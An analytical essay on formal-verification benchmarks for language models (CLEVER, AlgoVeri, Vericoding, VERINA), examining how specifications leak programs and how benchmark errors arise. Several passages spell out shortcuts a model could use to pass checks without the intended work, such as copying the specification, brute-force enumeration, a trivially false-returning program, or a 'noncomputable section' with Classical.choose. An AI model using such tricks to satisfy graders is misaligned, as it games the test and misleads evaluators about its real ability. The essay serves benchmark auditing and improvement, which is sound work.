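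The objection is weaker when the test is separate from the specification. In VERINA, Plausible's random values affect only the grading of a model's specification. The reference specification keeps its quantifiers, and a program must still satisfy it in full. In Verus-SpecGym, the specification must stay within what the macro can translate, so a writer who would have used an unbounded quantifier must express the condition another way.

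A definition can often be made executable without changing its meaning. A common divisor of two positive integers a and b can't be larger than a, so a definition of the greatest common divisor only needs to consider divisors up to a. Maximum flow is harder. An author could require that some cut through the network has a capacity equal to the value of the flow, which can be checked by execution because a network has only finitely many cuts. But this is equivalent to the original definition only because of the max-flow min-cut theorem, and a reader has to know the theorem to see that the specification is right.

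Zhao and colleagues also cite a report by the company Harmonic, which found errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications even though all the specifications had passed their tests. Testing evidently misses some errors, but without a comparable audit of specifications checked only by experts, the figure doesn't show that expert review, which AlgoVeri relies on, misses fewer.

### Specifications made from programs

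Many specifications contained a program before anyone thought of testing them, so testing can't be the whole explanation. Bursuc and colleagues say they built Vericoding partly because the specification in existing benchmarks sometimes "directly repeats an implementation of the algorithm". But Vericoding draws on several existing benchmarks, and the way it turns their programs into tasks can preserve the problem.

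To make a task from a verified program, Bursuc and colleagues delete the main implementation, the helper lemmas and the proofs, but they have to keep the definitions that the specification needs. The Fibonacci example in the Dafny manual, for instance, pairs a recursive definition with a fast loop. If someone deleted the loop and asked a model to replace it, the recursive function would still be there and would already satisfy the postcondition. Including an executable definition was not a mistake in the original program, because it does no harm unless the file is used to test a model.

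Translation between languages can also make specifications executable. Vericoding's Lean tasks include 440 from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and 172 from VerifiedCogen, a collection of Verus programs. A model translated them, and a model given a second prompt judged whether each translation preserved the preconditions and postconditions. This check can catch a translation that replaces a difficult postcondition with "true". But it compares meanings, and a Verus `spec` function keeps its meaning when it becomes an ordinary Lean definition that an implementation can call.

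Python exercises and library documentation had no formal specification to translate, so a model had to write one. Thakur and colleagues criticise FVAPPS, one of Vericoding's sources, because automatically generated specifications can be incomplete or leaky. Models may write specifications that look like programs because they are better at writing programs. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and they could also test its Python code. The model solved 153 of them in Python.

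However, in one experiment, Ye and colleagues gave models the reference program along with the description and asked for a specification. The program made little difference to the scores (o4-mini got 50.6% right with it and 51.0% without it), and manual inspection found no specification that simply reused it. This may be because the prompt asked for conditions that constrain the program's behaviour. Gemini and Claude had no reference program for the circle problem, but they wrote algorithms under instructions that required the specification to run. The instructions seem to matter more than whether the writer has a program.

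Human authors face a similar choice, and writing a specification that avoids the algorithm takes them longer. Some of the complicated non-computable specifications in CLEVER took Thakur and colleagues more than an hour each, well above their average. They also acknowledge that computable specifications are easier to verify.

### When the definition is an algorithm

For some tasks, even a patient author has little choice but to write an executable specification. Problem 162 of HumanEval is to compute the MD5 checksum of a text. MD5 turns a text of any length into a 128-bit number by padding the text, cutting it into blocks and mixing each block into a running state through a fixed series of additions, rotations and bit operations.

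A sorted list has a property that identifies it, whatever method produced it, but an MD5 checksum does not. Many functions make it hard to find two texts with the same checksum (MD5 no longer does), so requiring this wouldn't determine the checksum of any particular text. The postcondition therefore has to contain the procedure or refer to a library that does. Thakur and colleagues accept that a specification of MD5 must "by necessity" describe the exact computation.

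CLEVER leaves out the MD5 problem, and its stated reason is that no popular hashing library could be found for Lean. With such a library, the postcondition would have been one equation, and a call to the library would have satisfied it. CLEVER also gives a method for turning a computable definition into a non-computable one, but a definition of MD5 rewritten this way would still describe the same additions and rotations in the same order.

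Few tasks are as extreme as MD5, but in many others the specification also suggests the implementation. The count in `basic_57` could be defined without a fold, as the size of the set of positions where the element is below the threshold, but any programmer who read that definition would still think of the loop at once. An MD5 task could still measure something if it supplied a slow, readable version and required a fast one with a proof that the two always agree. Engineers who verify cryptographic code often work this way.

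### Hayes and Jones against Fuchs

Software engineers disagreed about executable specifications long before anyone tested language models on them. Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989) that a specification language shouldn't require everything written in it to run. That requirement rules out some of the clearest ways to define a result, such as quantifying over an infinite set or describing one function as the inverse of another. It also forces the writer to choose an algorithm. If several outputs are acceptable, the algorithm returns only one, so the specification excludes programs that return the others. They also worried that programmers would follow the specification's algorithm instead of looking for a better one. To find mistakes in a specification, they preferred proving general properties of it to running examples.

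Norbert Fuchs replied in *Specifications are (preferably) executable* (1992). Customers can't easily tell from a page of logic whether it describes what they want, but they can run a program and see what it does. Fuchs took specifications that Hayes and Jones had presented as non-executable and rewrote them in an executable logic language. He argued that they stayed almost as abstract and needed no new algorithms. In many cases, the computer could generate candidate outputs and test each one against the stated property.

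In another Codeforces problem from Verus-SpecGym, 1051B, the input is a range of integers, and the task is to divide them into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. A simple algorithm pairs the first number with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This works because any common divisor of two consecutive integers must also divide their difference, which is 1. For the numbers from 1 to 8, the pairs are 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8.

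If the postcondition required the output to equal the result of this algorithm, it would reject the sample answer in the problem statement (2–7, 4–1, 3–8 and 6–5), which is correct. Hayes and Jones are right about this case. As they feared, the specification would also give away the one idea that the problem requires.

Fuchs would instead keep the property and let the computer search. There are 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways to pair up the numbers from 1 to 8, and a computer can try them all in an instant. For twenty numbers there are 654,729,075, and the problem allows ranges of almost 300,000. The search is therefore fast enough to try out the specification on small inputs, but too slow to be a solution. A verifier might accept it as one anyway, provided the model can prove that the search always finds a valid pairing. The easiest proof is that pairing consecutive integers always works, and a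 model that finds this proof has also found the fast program.

Fuchs has the stronger argument about finding mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition for this problem that requires only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so it wrongly accepts 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3. A hack for the range from 3 to 6 contained this pair, and running the specification on it revealed the error. Hayes and Jones would have recommended trying to prove that every accepted pair has no common divisor greater than 1, which would also have revealed the error. But the provers that Ye and colleagues tried could settle fewer than 4% of specifications, and a failed proof doesn't show whether the specification or the prover is at fault.

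For this problem, a benchmark author can satisfy both positions. A postcondition that states the property can check any proposed set of pairs without searching for one, so it can catch mistakes, as Fuchs wanted, and leave the output open, as Hayes and Jones wanted. This works because checking a set of pairs is much easier than finding one. For the circles in 2074D, however, checking a count takes about as much work as producing it, so an author who wants a runnable check will probably have to write an algorithm.

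### When copying is legitimate

Thakur and colleagues write that a leaky specification lets a model "cheat". The word fits only if the model has broken a rule or ignored part of the request. Vericoding requires a program that meets the specification, normally without an English description that might add other requirements. Bursuc and colleagues also let a model change its program between attempts to make the proof easier. Returning the specification's own function is an extreme use of this permission. If the task requires only correctness, the copy is a legitimate answer.

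Reusing the specification can also be a good answer by ordinary programming standards. Programmers are supposed to call an existing function when it does what they need, since a second version is one more thing to maintain. The fold in `basic_57` is an example.

The case is different if the request includes a requirement that the specification leaves out. AlgoVeri's English descriptions name an algorithm, so a model that verifies a simpler one has not met the request. Someone who needs the 90th Fibonacci number within hours needs a fast enough program, even if the postcondition doesn't include a time limit.

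A legitimate answer can also give an evaluator very little information. Ye and colleagues report that models write better code when they can see the reference specification. They attribute the whole improvement to the models' understanding of the specification, because they say it can't be used directly as code. But the specification can be used as code in `basic_57` and similar tasks, so some of the improvement may come from copying.

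When a model copies the specification, even a user who cares only about correctness loses a check on the specification itself. Normally, a specification and a program are two separate descriptions of the same task, and a mistake in either one tends to make the proof fail. Suppose a user adopted Gemini's faulty postcondition for the circle problem. A model that worked out the count by columns would write a correct program but be unable to prove it, which might lead someone to recheck the specification. A model that copied the postcondition would succeed at the first attempt, so nobody would have a reason to recheck it.

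## Specifications written so that they cannot be run

To prevent copying, Thakur and colleagues wrote CLEVER's specifications as *non-computable* propositions, which they define as those that Lean can't evaluate or simplify through computation alone. They claim that this lets them "eliminate leakage". When they announced the benchmark on a Lean discussion forum, they added that models would have to reason symbolically instead of mirroring the specification.

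The paper's examples support only the weaker claim that rewriting a specification this way usually makes the proof longer. The program stays easy to recover, and incorrect programs satisfy several of the rewritten specifications.

### Four steps and two proofs

For each problem, the model has to complete four steps:

1. Write a formal specification from the English description.
2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to the handwritten reference specification.
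3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference specification.

The model solves the problem only if Lean accepts both proofs. Step 4 uses the reference specification so that a mistake in step 1 doesn't affect step 4. Two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them on all inputs.

Each reference specification takes a program and an input, and requires that there exist a result that the program returns for that input and that satisfies a condition. Thakur and colleagues added the existence requirement to cover termination. But Lean already requires a proof of termination before it accepts an ordinary function, so the program's output can always serve as the result. Only the condition matters, so the examples below omit the rest.

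### A palindrome with a bounded sum

In HumanEval problem 72, the program must return true exactly when a list of integers q is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. Let P be the statement that q is a palindrome, and S the statement that its sum is at most w. Thakur and colleagues give a computable version of the specification:

- result is true if and only if P and S.

From this, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the program `List.Palindrome q ∧ List.sum q ≤ w`, which is the right-hand side of the condition. Its proof is five routine commands that replace names with their definitions and simplify, after which both sides of the condition are the same.

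The non-computable version splits the condition into four implications:

- If result is true, then P.
- If result is true, then S.
- If not P, then result is not true.
- If not S, then result is not true.

Thakur and colleagues report that this time GPT-4o wrote a different program, which checks whether q equals its reverse and whether its sum is at most w. The program is correct, but its proof starts with the same five commands and fails at the next one, `intro h`. That command assumes the premise of an implication, but with four clauses to prove, the goal at that point is probably still a conjunction, which the proof would have to split first. Thakur and colleagues conclude that non-computable specifications force models to reason instead of copying.

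The comparison doesn't show this, because the program changed along with the specification. To verify the new program, a proof has to connect "q equals its reverse" with `List.Palindrome q`, and it would have to do so under the computable version too. GPT-4o could also have submitted its first program again. The result would then be "P and S", and the four clauses would become:

- If P and S, then P.
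- If P and S, then S.
- If not P, then not both P and S.
- If not S, then not both P and S.

All four are true whatever P and S mean, and Mathlib has a tactic, `tauto`, for proving statements of this kind. The copy would therefore still have worked, with one more command in the proof.

The four implications also have a more serious flaw. "If result is true, then P" and "if not P, then result is not true" are two ways of saying the same thing, and the same goes for the two clauses about S. None of the clauses ever requires the result to be true. This program satisfies all of them:

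```
def implementation (q : List Int) (w : Int) : Bool := false
```

The proof is a single simplification, so the version meant to prevent trivial answers accepts an answer more trivial than the copy. CLEVER also runs each program on a few example tests adapted from HumanEval, and this program would fail any test that expects "true". But a program that returns true for the tested palindromes and false for every other list would pass the tests and satisfy the specification.

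The specification is missing the clause "if P and S, then result is true". Adding it repairs the specification, but the specification then amounts to the computable version split into clauses.

### Three meanings of "non-computable"

Thakur and colleagues call the four implications non-computable partly because they are "expressed in Prop", Lean's type for statements to be proved. But every statement that a Lean proof can establish is in `Prop`, including the computable version and `result = fib n`. By this criterion, every Lean specification is non-computable, even those that a model can copy verbatim.

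Their definition suggests a narrower meaning, that Lean has no procedure for deciding whether the proposition is true. The palindrome specification doesn't fit this meaning either. One of Lean's own examples defines palindromes with an *inductive predicate*, a set of rules that generate all the true cases: the empty list is a palindrome, so is a list with one element, and adding the same element to both ends of a palindrome gives another palindrome. These rules are not a program, but GPT-4o's copy uses `List.Palindrome q` as a truth value in running code, which Lean allows only because its library also contains a procedure that decides whether a list is a palindrome. Lean can compare integers too, and it automatically combines such procedures across "and", "not" and "if … then". It can therefore evaluate the four implications for any given q, w and result, just as it can evaluate the computable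 version.

Lean has a decision procedure for a proposition only if somebody has written one, and a model can write a missing one itself. Undecidability in computability theory means instead that no procedure can exist, and a benchmark can hardly use propositions of that kind. If a task has exactly one correct result for every input and some program computes it, anyone can check a proposed result by running that program and comparing. Somebody could therefore write a Lean decision procedure for the specification of any solvable task with unique answers.

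Lean's keyword `noncomputable`, which CLEVER's method doesn't rely on, marks a definition for which Lean produces no runnable code, usually because the definition uses the axiom of choice to pick an object without describing how to find it. An ordinary function can't call such a definition to compute its result. The keyword is Lean's nearest equivalent to `ghost` in Dafny. An author could put it in front of `fib` to stop a model from calling the function, but the model could still retype it.

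A benchmark must keep the `noncomputable` keyword out of the *implementation*. If the model could mark its own program `noncomputable`, it could prove that an acceptable result exists for every input and define the program as "some such result". The correctness proof would take one line, but the program could not be run.

### Fibonacci numbers as a relation

The Fibonacci specification comes closer to the narrower meaning. Thakur and colleagues replace the recursive function with an inductive relation between n and F(n). With shorter names, it reads:

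```
inductive FibRel : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | base0 : FibRel 0 0
  | base1 : FibRel 1 1
  | step  : ∀ n a b, FibRel n a → FibRel (n + 1) b →
            FibRel (n + 2) (a + b)
```

The condition on the result is `FibRel n result`. The rule `step` means that if a is Fibonacci number n and b is the next one, then a + b is the one after that. The verbatim call is impossible because `FibRel` takes two numbers and produces a proposition, so a program can't give it n and get F(n) back. Lean also has no ready-made procedure for deciding `FibRel n result`.

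Gloeckle and colleagues call this remedy incomplete because the recursive function is easy to recover from the relation, and in their own system they restrict the implementation instead of disguising the specification. Their objection holds up when one writes out the copy. Each rule of the relation becomes one line of the program, and the result is the naive function `fib` from the earlier Lean example. The proof also has one line per rule:

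```
theorem fib_rel : ∀ n, FibRel n (fib n)
  | 0 => .base0
  | 1 => .base1
  | n + 2 => .step n (fib n) (fib (n + 1)) (fib_rel n) (fib_rel (n + 1))
```

The theorem refers to itself at n and n + 1, where the function calls itself, and this is how Lean expresses the induction. The model doesn't need to discover anything about Fibonacci numbers to write this proof. The proof is now three short cases instead of one word, about the same increase as when a model retypes a recursive function under a new name.

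The relation doesn't make the fast program any more attractive by comparison. To verify that program's helper, `go k a b`, against the relation, the model has to find the following statement:

- If FibRel i a and FibRel (i+1) b, then FibRel (i+k) (go k a b).

The proof is an induction on k that uses the rule `step` once for each increase of k. It is no harder than the proof against the recursive function, but the model still has to find the general statement, which a proof about copied code doesn't need.

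The relation matters more in step 2, where the model proves two specifications equivalent. Suppose the model's own specification is result = fib(n). The theorem above shows that `fib` satisfies the relation, but the model must also show that the rules never assign two different numbers to the same n. This takes another induction, over the ways the rules can generate a pair.

Thakur and colleagues contrast the relation with two Fibonacci specifications that they call computable. One of them requires the program's value at n + 2 to be the sum of its values at n and n + 1. Like the relation, this specification contains no separate function to call, so a model has to retype the recurrence. It differs from the relation mostly in notation. Both give two starting values and a rule for continuing, so both leak the program.

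The other computable version describes an array of n + 1 numbers that starts with 0 and 1, in which every later entry is the sum of the two before it. The result is the last entry. This gives away the faster algorithm, since filling the array from left to right takes about n additions. But the paper prints the three cases of this specification joined by "or":

- if n = 0, then result = 0; or
- if n = 1, then result = 1; or
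- if n is at least 2, then result is the last entry of such an array.

The specification as printed accepts any result for any n. It joins its implications with "or", so only one of them has to be true, and an implication with a false premise is always true. Since n can't be both 0 and 1, at least one of the first two implications has a false premise. Thakur and colleagues presumably meant "and". This version only illustrates leakage and isn't one of CLEVER's reference specifications. Its program takes a list where it should take a number, so probably nobody compiled it.

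### Disguised arithmetic

Many CLEVER problems are too simple for an inductive relation. Problem 53 is to add two integers, x and y. The obvious specification, res = x + y, contains the program. Thakur and colleagues instead require

res − x − y = 0

and describe the specification as one that deliberately obfuscates the target behaviour. Anyone who can solve an equation for res can recover the program, and Lean can evaluate the equation for any three integers. The disguise resembles the subtractions in VERINA's counting task `basic_57`. The correctness proof for the program x + y still takes only a few commands, because Lean's tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities automatically.

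A sample problem in CLEVER's prompts, separate from the 161 tasks, uses a more elaborate disguise. The task is to compute the absolute value of an integer x. Writing f for the program, the specification requires that:

- f(x) is at least 0;
- f(−x) = f(x);
- f(x) = 0 if and only if x = 0;
- if x is at least 0, then f(−x) + f(x) = 2x;
- if x is at most 0, then f(−x) + f(x) = −2x.

This specification reduces to a program, though it doesn't look like one. Since f(−x) equals f(x), the sum f(−x) + f(x) is 2f(x), so f(x) is x if x is at least 0 and −x if x is at most 0. A programmer can work this out with a little algebra, but the sample proof takes about two dozen lines, most of them for distinguishing cases and solving inequalities. If the specification had defined the result as "−x if x is negative, otherwise x", the same program would have needed only a one-word proof.

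Problem 139 shows that a disguise can also change the specification's meaning. The *Brazilian factorial* of n is the product of all the factorials from n! down to 1!. For n = 4, it is 24 × 6 × 2 × 1 = 288. Each value is therefore n! times the previous one, and this recurrence would give the program away. Thakur and colleagues turn the multiplication into a division:

result / n! = f(n−1), for n greater than 0.

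Claude 3.7, working with a proof-search agent called COPRA, solved this problem with a program that returns 1 for n = 0 and otherwise multiplies n! by the value for n − 1. Many of the proof's 35 lines cancel the factorial that the specification introduced.

The specification for problem 139 divides natural numbers, and Lean drops the remainder. For n = 5, it requires that the result divided by 120 be 288. The correct value, 34,560, satisfies this, but so do the next 119 numbers, which are wrong. Rearranging the equation is harmless in problem 53 because switching between addition and subtraction on integers doesn't change which answers satisfy it.

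### Evaluating an expression

The most elaborate example is HumanEval problem 160, in which the program evaluates an arithmetic expression such as 2 + 3 * 4 − 5, given as a list of strings. Unlike Python, Lean has no built-in function for this, so Thakur and colleagues had to define the value of an expression themselves.

The computable version is a small interpreter that a model could call directly. It converts the strings into numbers and operators, then goes through the list twice, first to multiply and divide, then to add and subtract.

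The non-computable version consists of three inductive relations, stacked so that each includes everything in the one below. A typical rule has this form:

- If one list of strings has the value a and another has the value b, then the first list, followed by an operator, followed by the second, has the value that the operator gives for a and b.

The middle relation has a rule like this for multiplication and division, and the top relation has one for addition and subtraction. Each rule describes how two expressions combine into a longer one, but a program starts with the long expression and has to work out where to divide it. This time, the rewriting hides how to find that place, so a model must still design the scan through the list. The layers do suggest the order in which to handle the operators, and the program can still call the ordinary function that applies a single operator to two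 numbers.

But the printed relations don't define the value of an expression correctly. The bottom relation should presumably contain only single numbers, but it also has a rule that combines two lists with any of the four operators. The operators can therefore apply in any order. For 2 + 3 * 4 − 5, there are five ways to place the brackets:

| Order of operations | Value |
|---|---|
| (2 + (3 * 4)) − 5 | 9 |
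| 2 + ((3 * 4) − 5) | 9 |
| ((2 + 3) * 4) − 5 | 15 |
| (2 + 3) * (4 − 5) | −5 |
| 2 + (3 * (4 − 5)) | −1 |

The specification accepts all four values, though only 9 is correct. A program that ignores precedence and works from left to right would return 15, and a model could prove that the program meets the specification.

Even if the extra rule were deleted, the top relation would still let 5 − 3 − 1 mean 5 − (3 − 1), which is 3 instead of 1. To prevent this, the right-hand operand in each rule would have to come from the relation below. With both changes, the three relations would form the standard textbook grammar for arithmetic. Programmers have routine methods for turning such a grammar into an evaluator, so the repaired specification would come close to describing the program. The model would still have to write the program and prove that it divides the list correctly.

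### Which specification the model sees

A specification can leak a program only to a model that sees it. Thakur and colleagues describe the reference specification as hidden, but their paper is inconsistent about when. In their pseudocode, the model writes the program from the English description and its *own* specification, then proves the program correct against the reference. But their sample prompt for writing the program contains a specification called `problem_spec`, the name of the reference. It is the absolute-value specification with f(−x) = f(x), and the sample prompt for the equivalence proof labels the same text as the ground truth. The models probably saw the reference before they wrote the program, because the sample prompt is closer than the pseudocode to what they received.

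If the model saw only its own specification, a non-computable reference would affect only the two proofs, not how the model found the program. The model could still write a specification that runs and copy the program from it. In the sample answer for the absolute value, the specification requires the result to be x if x is at least 0 and −x if x is negative, and the program repeats this almost word for word. The model would have worked out the formula from the English description, so this wouldn't be leakage from the benchmark.

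Vericoding does not have this ambiguity. It reuses CLEVER's problems and shows the model the specification from the start, so the specification must not be something the model can copy as its implementation.

### The cost of writing them

Writing and reviewing the 161 specifications took an average of 40 minutes each, or about 107 hours in total. To check that the tasks were feasible, Thakur and colleagues also proved a small random sample of them by hand, with proofs of 10 to 225 lines.

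This effort did not produce a reliable set of specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, using three AI agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The agents attempted every task and could report that a mistake in the benchmark made it impossible if they gave an argument or a counterexample. The researchers found arguably erroneous reference specifications, which contradicted the English description or the tests, in 80 of the 161 problems. Another four problems were impossible because of other fixed parts of the file. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all these findings.

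The audit found that the references tend to be too permissive, and the palindrome, Brazilian factorial and expression examples show how rewriting can have this effect. Each began with a clear definition of the answer and lost part of it when it was rewritten as clauses or rules. The audit can't show that CLEVER's style caused the errors, because it didn't compare specifications written that way with executable ones. A reader can easily miss that part of a definition has been lost, because every clause is true of the correct program. Testing the specification on wrong answers is a better way to find the loss. Sosso and colleagues cite a separate study that tested CLEVER's specifications automatically and flagged 18 as defective, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak.

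The errors also undermine the equivalence proofs. In its first run, Claude wrote specifications for all 161 problems and proved 59 of them equivalent to the reference. It attributed 66 of the failures to errors in the reference alone and 9 to errors in its own specification alone. In another 22 cases, it judged that both specifications were reasonable readings of an ambiguous description. Sosso and colleagues later took 105 problems that Claude had failed in a second run, which used more detailed instructions, and asked it to write several specifications for each so that one might match the reference. Of the 290 specifications it wrote, 15 were equivalent to the reference.

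### From one solved problem to 59

CLEVER looked very hard in 2025, when Thakur and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 on it with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. No system completed all four steps on more than one of the 161 problems, and that problem was adding two integers. Claude 3.7 with COPRA did best at writing and verifying programs, succeeding on 14 problems. No system proved more than three of its specifications equivalent to the reference.

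These low scores did not show that the specifications had stopped leaking, because a model that recovers the program from the specification but fails to prove it correct gets the same score as a model that never found the program. Most of the programs compiled and passed the example tests, including about 65% of Claude's, but only a few came with a valid proof.

By 2026, Sosso and colleagues' agents completed all four steps on up to 59 problems. Given reference specifications that the audit had found sound, the agents wrote and verified programs for 67.9% to 92.3% of them, depending on the agent. These agents had better tools than the 2025 systems and different time limits, so the gain isn't due to the models alone. Sosso and colleagues also cite Goedel-Code-Prover, a specialised prover that proved 54.0% of CLEVER's correctness theorems for programs it was given. They conclude that CLEVER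 no longer challenges modern provers as it was designed to.

None of these scores measures how often a model copied its program from the specification. They do show that CLEVER's main obstacle to copying, a longer proof, has become much smaller. Replacing a function with a relation adds an induction to the proof, and replacing a sum with a difference adds some algebra. Both were obstacles for the models of 2025. A stronger prover overcomes them without devising a better program, and the recursive function is still just as easy to read off the Fibonacci relation.

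In one CLEVER problem, the task is to return the nth Fibonacci number that is prime. The specification makes the program obvious. It goes through the Fibonacci numbers, tests each one and stops at the nth prime. But Lean requires a proof that this search ends for every n, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers.

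## Specifications that state a property of the answer

CLEVER's inductive relations still describe how to build the answer, so a model can turn the rules back into a program. A relational specification can avoid this because it contains no function to call and no steps to copy. For example, a relational specification for sorting requires the output to be an ascending permutation of the input.

Zhao and colleagues apply this idea strictly to AlgoVeri's dynamic programming tasks. Dynamic programming solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it and storing their answers. Textbooks usually present such an algorithm as a recursive definition of the answer, and a specification that used this definition would reveal the algorithm. The specifications for these tasks therefore avoid recursive definitions. In all three languages, they use the same definition of global optimality, which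 requires that the result is achievable and that no achievable result is better.

### The longest increasing subsequence

The task is to return the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. An increasing subsequence consists of some of the list's elements in their original order, each larger than the one before. In the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the longest ones have three elements, for example 3, 4, 5.

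AlgoVeri represents a subsequence by the positions of its elements. A list of positions is valid if the positions increase, if they all lie within the original list, and if the values at those positions increase. Counting from zero, the subsequence 3, 4, 5 has the positions 0, 2, 4. The postcondition has two main clauses:

- Some valid list of positions has exactly as many entries as the result says.
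- No valid list of positions has more.

Without the first clause, a program could return the length of the whole list. Without the second, it could return 0.

A recursive specification of the same task would define L(i), the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends at position i of a list s:

- L(i) = 1 + the largest L(j) among earlier positions j with s[j] < s[i], or 1 if there are none.
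- result = the largest L(i), or 0 if the list is empty.

For 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the values of L are 1, 1, 2, 1, 3. If this definition runs as written on a list already in ascending order, L(i) calls itself for every earlier position and makes 2^i calls in total. Computing L for all 30 elements of such a list takes 2³⁰ − 1 calls, or about 1.07 billion. A program that stores each L(i) in a table needs only 435 comparisons. Converting the recursion to a table is routine, because the recurrence is already the algorithm's main idea.

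The recursive specification would also remove the most interesting part of the proof. To verify the table against it, a model needs only the invariant that every entry so far equals L at that position, which doesn't involve subsequences. Under AlgoVeri's specification, the model must also prove that no increasing subsequence ending at position i has more than L(i) elements, and that one with L(i) elements exists. The upper bound holds because removing the last element of such a subsequence leaves either nothing or an increasing subsequence that ends at an earlier position j with a smaller value. If anything remains, it has at most L(j) elements, so the whole subsequence has at most L(j) + 1, which is at most L(i).

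A model may still use the recurrence. Zhao and colleagues suggest in their prompts that the model write helper specifications for dynamic programming problems and prove that these imply global optimality. But the model has to come up with the recurrence, and the verifier checks that it is right. If the recurrence were the specification, only a human reader could catch a mistake in it.

Zhao and colleagues concede that the same definition can be unidiomatic in Lean, where people normally define functions by recursion and prove properties of them. They accept the extra difficulty so that the task means the same in every language.

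Zhao and colleagues contrast their specification with Vericoding's three versions of the task. The Dafny and Verus versions accept a program that always returns 0. The Lean version is complete, and Zhao and colleagues call it a much harder exam. But its postcondition builds a list of all subsequences, keeps the increasing ones, and takes their lengths. It then requires the result to be in this list of lengths and no length to exceed it. Only this last requirement is relational. The steps before it are ordinary Lean code, so a model can copy them and return the largest length, which gives a correct but impractically slow solution. The proof needs little more than the facts that the largest element of a non-empty list belongs to the list and that the empty subsequence keeps the list of lengths from being empty.

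### Trying every candidate

AlgoVeri's version provides no such list, but a model can write a program that builds one. The postcondition refers to the infinitely many sequences of integers, but a valid sequence of positions must increase and stay within the bounds of the original list, so a list of n elements has only 2ⁿ candidates. The program can generate them all, test each one, and return the greatest length among those that pass. For 30 elements, it would test about 1.07 billion candidates.

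This is slow, but it simplifies the proof. The model has to prove that its list of candidates is complete and that its test agrees with the specification. Optimality then follows, because the program has compared the result with every valid alternative. The proof doesn't need to cover what happens when the last element is removed from a subsequence. Much of this work is already done in Lean, where Mathlib has a function that lists all sublists of a list and a theorem that none is missing.

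The same plan works for other optimisation tasks, where it can avoid more proof work. Zhao and colleagues define maximum flow in the same style. To verify an efficient algorithm, a model would normally find a cut whose capacity equals the flow, whereas a program that tries every flow needs no cuts. AlgoVeri's flows are whole numbers and its capacities are at most 100,000, so there are finitely many flows to try. But a network with only ten edges of that capacity has 100,001¹⁰, or about 10⁵⁰, ways to assign a number to each edge.

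In Dafny and Verus, this specification contains recursive functions that add up the flow into and out of each node, which it needs to state that no flow is lost on the way. A model could retype these functions to test its candidates, and in Lean, where the sums are ordinary functions, it could call them directly. But they don't help it find a good flow. A recursive definition can be copied as a solution only if it computes the answer, rather than something needed to check it.

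Enumeration isn't strictly copying, but it avoids the algorithm the task was meant to test. AlgoVeri relies on its LLM judge to detect enumeration.

### Asking the language to choose

Some languages have a construct that turns a postcondition into a program without an explicit search. Dafny's is the *assign-such-that* statement, written `:|`, which gives a variable some value that meets a condition. Suppose the task is to find the integer square root of a natural number n, the largest whole number whose square is at most n. The postcondition is r² ≤ n < (r + 1)², and a model could paste it into the body:

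```
r :| 0 <= r <= n && r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1);
```

After this statement, Dafny can assume that r meets the condition, so the postcondition follows immediately. But Dafny requires a proof that a suitable r exists. The proof is by induction, since if r is the root of n, then either r or r + 1 is the root of n + 1. The compiler turns the statement into a search through the possible values. For n = 10¹², the search tries about a million candidates, whereas a binary search takes about 40 steps.

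The compiler accepts this statement in running code only if the condition is runnable and the compiler can find a way to list the candidates. AlgoVeri's condition for the longest increasing subsequence meets neither requirement, because the test for valid positions is a ghost function and the quantifier covers all sequences of integers. A model could use the statement in ghost code, which doesn't have to run, but then the program couldn't return the value. To use it in running code, the model would have to write a runnable test over a finite range, which again means writing an enumeration.

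Lean's counterpart is `Classical.choose`, which takes a proof that some object has a property and returns such an object. A companion theorem, `Classical.choose_spec`, states that the returned object has the property. A model that may mark its program `noncomputable` can therefore write the program with `Classical.choose` and prove it correct in one line with `Classical.choose_spec`. For the longest increasing subsequence, the model would only need to prove that one exists, which is easy because the empty subsequence is always increasing and no subsequence is longer than the list.

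Without that keyword, Lean rejects a program that uses `Classical.choose` for its result. Mathlib has a runnable alternative for natural numbers, `Nat.find`, which tries 0, 1, 2 and so on. It requires a procedure that decides whether each number has the property, so it has much the same limits as Dafny's statement.

To enforce runnable code in Lean, a benchmark has to check more than the keyword in front of the main function. In both AlgoVeri and Vericoding, the line that declares this function is fixed and begins with a plain `def`, but the space for helper code comes before it. A model could write `noncomputable section` there, and Lean would then mark later definitions as non-computable where necessary. Zhao and colleagues forbid eight devices in their Lean prompt, including `sorry`, `axiom` and `unsafe`, but not `noncomputable`. The list that Bursuc and colleagues give their models doesn't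 include it either. The scripts that check the answers may check for devices that the prompts don't mention, and neither group reports a model using this trick. Running the program on a single input would expose it, because there would be no code to run.

### Convert, add, convert back

Vericoding's binary addition task is a mixed case. Its central condition is

str2int(add(a, b)) = str2int(a) + str2int(b).

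This equation is relational because it doesn't give the output list. But `str2int`, which turns binary digits into a number, is itself a program that a model can use for half of the computation. After converting the inputs and adding them, the model only has to write the conversion back to digits, which repeatedly divides the sum by two and records the remainders.

The proof needs two facts about the conversion back into digits: it produces only zeros and ones, and applying `str2int` to its output returns the original number. Both follow by induction, because every number equals its remainder after division by two plus twice the quotient. Adding digit by digit with carries, as taught in school, needs an induction of about the same length, so the conversion saves little work for addition alone. But the tasks belong to a family of 62 that Bursuc and colleagues built from 13 functions on large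 numbers, which are common in cryptography, and the same two facts apply to all of them. If a task asked for a product instead of a sum, the program that converts would change by one symbol, whereas digit-by-digit multiplication would need a new algorithm and a new proof.

The program would also miss the point of the exercise, because it would implement none of the large-number arithmetic itself. Lean and Dafny have built-in routines for arithmetic on numbers of any size, and the conversion lets the program use them.

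Bursuc and colleagues report no check against this shortcut. They say that ghost functions partly mitigate leakage in Dafny and Verus, but in Dafny a model could retype `str2int` in a few lines. In Verus, the types prevent the shortcut, because the largest built-in integer type for executable code holds 128 bits and the task allows far longer lists. To convert such a list, a model would first have to write its own large-number arithmetic, which is the task itself.

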